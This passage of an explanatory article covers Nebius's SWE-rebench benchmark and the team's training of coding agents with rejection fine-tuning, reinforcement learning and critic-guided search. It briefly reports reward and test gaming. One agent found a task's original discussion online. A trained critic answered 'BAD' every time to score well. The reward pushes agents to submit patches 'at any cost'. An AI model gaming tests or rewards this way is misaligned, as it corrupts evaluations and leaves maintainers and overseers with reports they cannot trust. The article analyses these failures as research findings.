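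Tests that reject valid fixes are a more serious problem, given how many the team found in its own *Longtail-SWE* tasks. In his 2026 talk, Badertdinov said the team collects 10% more tasks than it needs, discards those that prove faulty when agents attempt them, and then checks the final set by hand. The function names the team added in February should also help. But the leaderboard doesn't report how many faulty tasks remain. In October 2025, all the models together solved only 72.5% of the tasks across all their attempts, and the rest could have been very hard or broken.

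A broken task that no model can pass lowers all the scores and leaves the order unchanged. A task distorts the ranking when one model happens to choose the name or wording that the test requires and another, equally correct, does not. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would require a benchmark to publish the results of its checks and a second score on its cleanest tasks. SWE-rebench marks which tasks had function names added and which results are at risk of contamination, but its table has no second score.

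Scores from different months are not comparable either. AI-Radar reported a top score of 52.9% on the 48 tasks from January 2026, against 65.3% in February. The scores of seven models with known results in both months rose by 13 to 21 points, although the models had not changed. The February tasks may have been easier, but the team had also removed the step limit and added the function names. Claude Code, which the change to the step limit didn't affect, gained only 5.5 points. This suggests the new rules caused much of the increase, though Claude Code is a single agent with its own software updates.

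Fresh tasks don't prevent every kind of cheating, and in one run an agent found a task's original discussion online.

Nebius also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells access to open-weight models through Token Factory and gains if they compare well with closed ones. There is no public evidence that this has biased the ranking. Closed models took the top two places in February, and the notes describe weaknesses of open-weight models, such as the 8.1 million tokens that Qwen3-Coder-Next used per task. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, MiniMax and StepFun have all donated credits for running their models, so the team has ties to developers of both closed and open-weight models.

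The team still chooses which models to include and which settings to use, and these choices can move a model up or down. Badertdinov said that one or two runs a month turn out to be invalid. Junie, for example, first ran mainly on Gemini 3 Flash, and the team later reran it with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can check some of this work, because Harbor, a platform for running agent tests, hosts 860 of the leaderboard's tasks with their software environments.

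### Who uses it?

Researchers have mostly used SWE-rebench for its data. A Stanford lab's database of AI test results includes the released SWE-rebench trajectories of one agent, but not the leaderboard's scores. Wizwand's benchmark results page, *Software Issue Resolution on SWE-rebench full Python v2*, reports that the agent Orchard-SWE solved 22.4% of V2's Python tasks in May 2026.

The leaderboard is meant for developers choosing between models. Badertdinov says he reads all the comments on X and on LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum popular with people who run models on their own machines, and adds the models that seem most relevant. He has turned down some requests, including one to score a role-playing model.

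The large labs' interest is harder to judge. Badertdinov said that some frontier labs had trained models on the first SWE-rebench dataset, but he didn't name them. Five developers gave credits for the leaderboard, so they at least wanted their models on it or were willing to help. In the launch announcements that Ganhotra discusses, however, the labs advertise their scores on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and their own private tests.

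## How does the team train coding agents, and what did it find?

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's main training experiment. The team trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using its own attempts and the test results, without showing it any work by a stronger model. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved rose from about one in nine to almost two in five.

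Most earlier reinforcement learning on language models used problems with a single answer, such as a sum, which a program can check immediately. A coding agent may issue thirty commands before it submits a patch and gets a score, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. If an agent fails on the bill splitter, it may have opened the wrong file at step 4 or made a bad edit at step 28, and the score doesn't show which. Training then makes every step of that attempt less likely, including the sensible ones. Attempts are also slow to run, and an unreliable test can give a good patch a 0. One earlier project, SWE-RL, avoided much of this by having the model write the whole patch at once, but a model trained that way gets no practice at reacting to error messages.

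### First phase: imitating its own successes

The researchers began with the 21,336 tasks of the first SWE-rebench dataset and kept 7,249. They removed tasks whose tests depended on names an agent would have to guess, and tasks whose fixes touched more than seven files or were at least 500 lines long. They also removed tasks with the worst quality label and tasks whose tests gave different results across 50 runs.

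The original model's biggest problem was formatting. The scaffold required one command per turn, in a marked block, but the model often left out the marker or sent several commands together. Golubev and colleagues had the model attempt each task ten times, with a worked example in the prompt, and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, about 9% of the total. They trained the model to imitate those attempts, skipping any turn that had caused a formatting error. This method, called *rejection fine-tuning* because it discards failed attempts, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%.

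### Second phase: reinforcement learning

Rejection fine-tuning ignores failures. The second phase uses them too, by comparing attempts at the same task. In each round the current model makes ten attempts at each of 300 tasks (100 later in training), and every attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the other nine:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − R̄) / (σ + δ)

Here Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, R̄ is the average of the ten rewards, σ is their standard deviation and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If three of ten attempts succeed, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each failure about −0.65. Rarer successes count for more, and a lone success in ten would get +3.0. If all ten attempts earn the same reward, the program drops the group because there is nothing to compare.

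The same advantage then applies to every *token* (a word or word fragment) that the model wrote in the attempt. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the others, within limits. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. The training program maximises the average, over all tokens, of

min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) × Â)

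where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds. In the first stage the bounds were 0.8 and 1.3. A token in a successful attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 therefore gets no further push once it reaches 0.13, and one in a failed attempt gets none below 0.08. The uneven bounds come from DAPO, a 2025 refinement of an older method called GRPO. The extra room at the top helps unlikely choices become more common, so the model doesn't settle too early on a few habits. DAPO also averages over tokens instead of attempts, which gives long attempts more weight.

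DAPO normally penalises answers with too many tokens. Golubev and colleagues penalised steps instead. An attempt of n steps loses nothing if n is below a threshold L, and otherwise has this added to its reward:

(L − n) / (T − L)

T is the maximum number of steps. With the first stage's settings, L = 10 and T = 40, an attempt of 25 steps loses half a point. A success that takes all 40 steps scores zero, the same as a failure within ten steps. If the program computes advantages from the final reward, as the paper's order of operations implies, the penalty also breaks the tie between ten failures of different lengths and gives the shorter ones a positive advantage.

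The first stage used all 7,249 tasks and a context of 65,000 tokens. When progress slowed, the team doubled the context to 131,000 and the step limit to 80. It also cut the list to 2,028 tasks by removing those the model usually solved and those it had never solved. The penalty threshold stayed at 10 steps, so a 25-step attempt now lost only 0.21 points. Attempts grew noticeably longer in this stage, probably in part because the penalty was milder.

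The two stages took more than 100 rounds on 128 Nvidia H200 processors. In each round, training could not begin until the slowest attempt had finished, which left some processors idle. The researchers accepted the idle time so that the model always learned from attempts made by its latest version.

### Results

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | May 2025 split, pass@1 | June 2025 split, pass@1 |
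|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.6% | 62.2% | 36.8% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 46.9% | 69.4% | 41.3% | 38.3% |

The model's score more than doubled on the two monthly SWE-rebench splits, which the team had kept out of training, so the model had not merely memorised an old benchmark. The model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, which is much larger.

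Most of the improvement came from the first stage of reinforcement learning. The second stage raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.3 points, lowered it by 1.5 on the May split and raised it by 0.5 on the June split. The pass@10 figures imply only about 40 tasks in each monthly split, so both monthly changes amount to less than one task. Some of the gain on Verified may come from a longer context rather than training, because the team tested the first-stage model with 65,000 tokens of context and the final model with 131,000.

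Other groups got similar scores in 2025. DeepSWE, which also used reinforcement learning without a stronger model's help, raised Qwen3-32B from 23.0% to 42.2%, a smaller gain than Nebius's but a higher final score, with a model less than half the size. Among agents trained to imitate a stronger model, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 40.2%, Skywork-SWE-32B 38.0% and SWE-Gym-32B 20.6%. The starting models and training tasks differed, so it isn't clear from these scores which method is better, but an agent could match the best imitators of the time without learning from a stronger model. The top score on SWE-bench Verified is now 97%, so all of these results are of historical interest.

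### Two ways to spoil a training run

Golubev and colleagues advise caution about discarding attempts that overrun the context, which researchers often do because scoring a cut-off attempt seems unfair. In their runs, many of the overlong attempts came from agents stuck in a loop, repeating the same few actions. If those attempts are discarded, looping never earns a negative advantage, and the model may do it more often.

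The second problem came from upgrading vLLM, the program that generates the model's text, midway through training. The new version switched on two filters, top-k and min-p, that stop the model from picking unlikely tokens. Scores improved at first, then fell after five to ten rounds.

The cause was an error in the ratio ρ. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the filters remove alternatives with a total probability of 0.2, the software picks that token with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, but the training formula still divides by 0.5. Small errors like this affect every update and add up, though the first few scores after the upgrade gave no reason to undo it. Performance recovered when the team turned the filters off.

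### Choosing among attempts

The final model solved 39.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 58.4% at least once in ten attempts. A perfect judge choosing among the ten patches would have added 19 points without more training. The team had worked on such judges since 2024, when it reported a score of 40.6% in Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents*. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account.

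They start from how quickly errors accumulate. An agent that chooses correctly 80% of the time and can't recover from a mistake gets through ten steps only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A chess program deals with this by trying a move, looking ahead, and going back to try another. An agent in a container can't reliably go back. Tools for saving a running container may lose shared memory or break the links between background processes. Repeating all the commands in a fresh container is slow, and may lead somewhere else if a program depends on the clock or on chance. Zainullina and colleagues call such an environment *non-serializable*, and they tried two kinds of search that only move forward:

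- In *one-step lookahead*, the model proposes several commands at each step. A second model, the *critic*, estimates how likely each is to lead to success, and the agent runs only the best one.
- In *trajectory selection*, the agent makes several complete attempts and the critic picks one.

Lookahead adds less to an agent's running cost than might be expected, because most of that cost comes from rereading the agent's long history, and the extra proposals add only to what it writes.

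The critic was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that the team trained on 80,000 successful and failed trajectories to predict the final reward at each step. The training target for each step blended the trajectory's actual result, which is a noisy measure of how good any one command was, with the critic's own estimate at the next step, which is steadier but may be wrong. A setting called λ controlled the blend, from 0 (next estimate only) to 1 (final result only), and 0.7 worked best.

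The main comparison used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. If an attempt ended without a submission, the agent could start again, up to ten times.

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and best of 10 | 44.1% | not tested |

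The GPT-4o result is more surprising because the critic was not trained on any of that model's attempts. With only fifty tasks, the percentages have a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of tasks, but the gains are large and appear with both models.

On all 500 tasks, the Qwen agent scored 40.8% with eight proposals per step and 15 attempts per task. The reinforcement learning paper's agent, built on a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, came within two points of that score with a single attempt per task, which makes it far cheaper for anyone who has to run an agent many times.

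Search also has a weakness that more computing doesn't fix. Lookahead favours commands that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates, so the estimates for failing attempts gradually rise. Using more than eight proposals per step brought no further gain.

In *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, a 2025 follow-up to Nebius's first search post, Boris Yangel and Sergey Polezhaev tested a reasoning model as a critic. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B an agent's complete attempt and prompted it to reason in writing before answering "GOOD" or "BAD". With prompting alone, it rated too many attempts "GOOD", because agents' attempts usually look plausible.

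They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with one point for each correct verdict. It soon answered "BAD" every time, whatever its own reasoning, since most of the training attempts were failures and this scored fairly well. Equal numbers of good and bad attempts cured that. But when a critic has to pick one patch out of ten, a single bad patch with a high rating can ruin the choice, so Yangel and Polezhaev also tried rewards that punish false approval:

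| Version | Good patch approved | Bad patch rejected | Bad patch approved | Good patch rejected | Approves above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 80% |

The last column, calculated from the rewards, shows how likely a patch must be to be correct before "GOOD" earns more on average than "BAD". In the strictest version, if a patch has probability p of being correct, "GOOD" earns 0.5p − (1 − p) on average and "BAD" earns 1 − p, and the two are equal at p = 0.8.

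The researchers ranked attempts by running the critic ten times on each and averaging the verdicts. A critic trained with the right amount of caution chose best, and the balanced version chose worst. The cautious critics also did best on attempts by other models in a different scaffold, though their lead was small when the other model was strong. These tests again used 50 tasks, so small differences between critics mean little.

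No critic came close to perfect. In one case, an agent changed a function correctly and tested it, but missed a second function in another file that needed the same change. The agent had never opened that file, so the critic had no information about it. Yangel and Polezhaev conclude that further progress may require running the patch rather than just reading about it.

### Back to imitation, and what others do now

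In December 2025, according to the dates on Nebius' *Openhands Trajectories*, the team released two models trained by imitation, a simpler method than reinforcement learning. Nebius explains that reinforcement learning needs software that can generate attempts and train at the same time, and that it takes many experiments to keep stable. Imitation runs on ordinary training software. This time the examples came from a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, which had produced 32,161 successful trajectories.

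Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score from 25.7% to 50.3% on the 484 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the team could run, and the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 61.7%. The teacher scored 66.5%. Training the smaller model took 65 hours on 16 processors. That model easily beat the 2025 reinforcement learning result, but it started from a newer model, used a different scaffold and had a strong teacher, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. On 49 SWE-rebench tasks from September 2025, the smaller model scored 28.1% and the larger scored 34.2%.

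Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* takes the same approach further, with the same teacher and 155,000 successful trajectories. Its version of Qwen3-32B scores 59.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

Large developers now tend to combine imitation and reinforcement learning, as in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. NVIDIA first trained the model on a teacher's trajectories, using tasks from SWE-rebench and two other collections. It then used reinforcement learning on 21 kinds of problem, followed by a separate stage for software engineering, where attempts are slow enough to hold up the rest of the training. The reward is still pass or fail, but the agent practises with the tool formats of several commercial scaffolds. It keeps making attempts while training runs, using a model at most one version behind the one being trained. NVIDIA also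 limits the effect of mismatches between the probabilities in its generating and training software, the kind of fault that disrupted the Nebius run. For some of the training, it scores single steps against an expert's, which avoids relying on one reward for a whole attempt.

NVIDIA's use of the tasks is better evidence of the team's influence than any similarity in method, because many groups were working on reinforcement learning for agents at the same time.

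### The researchers' own remarks on risk

Golubev and colleagues warn that their reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost". A wrong patch and an admission of defeat after the same number of steps earn the same reward, so the agent loses nothing by guessing, even though a maintainer then has to review the guess. They suggest training the model to state its confidence, or measuring its uncertainty about the next word, so that it can stop when a fix is unlikely, but they did not test either idea in that work. Another possible remedy, similar to the penalty for false approval in the critic experiments, is to penalize a wrong patch more than no patch.

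Zainullina and colleagues also worry that search could widen the lead of well-funded users because it exchanges "money for capability", although it may also help open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Nebius sells the computing power that search uses, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

In the first SWE-rebench paper, Golubev and his co-authors give the broadest warning, that their benchmark "may also accelerate the development of increasingly autonomous AI systems". They also mention the risks of people relying too much on AI-written code and using agents to plant security holes. In response, they propose openness and careful evaluation, which help outsiders see what agents can do but do little about deliberate misuse, because anyone can download the training tasks. In the V2 paper, which released many more tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues discuss narrower precautions,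 such as using only openly licensed projects and scanning the tasks for leaked passwords and keys.
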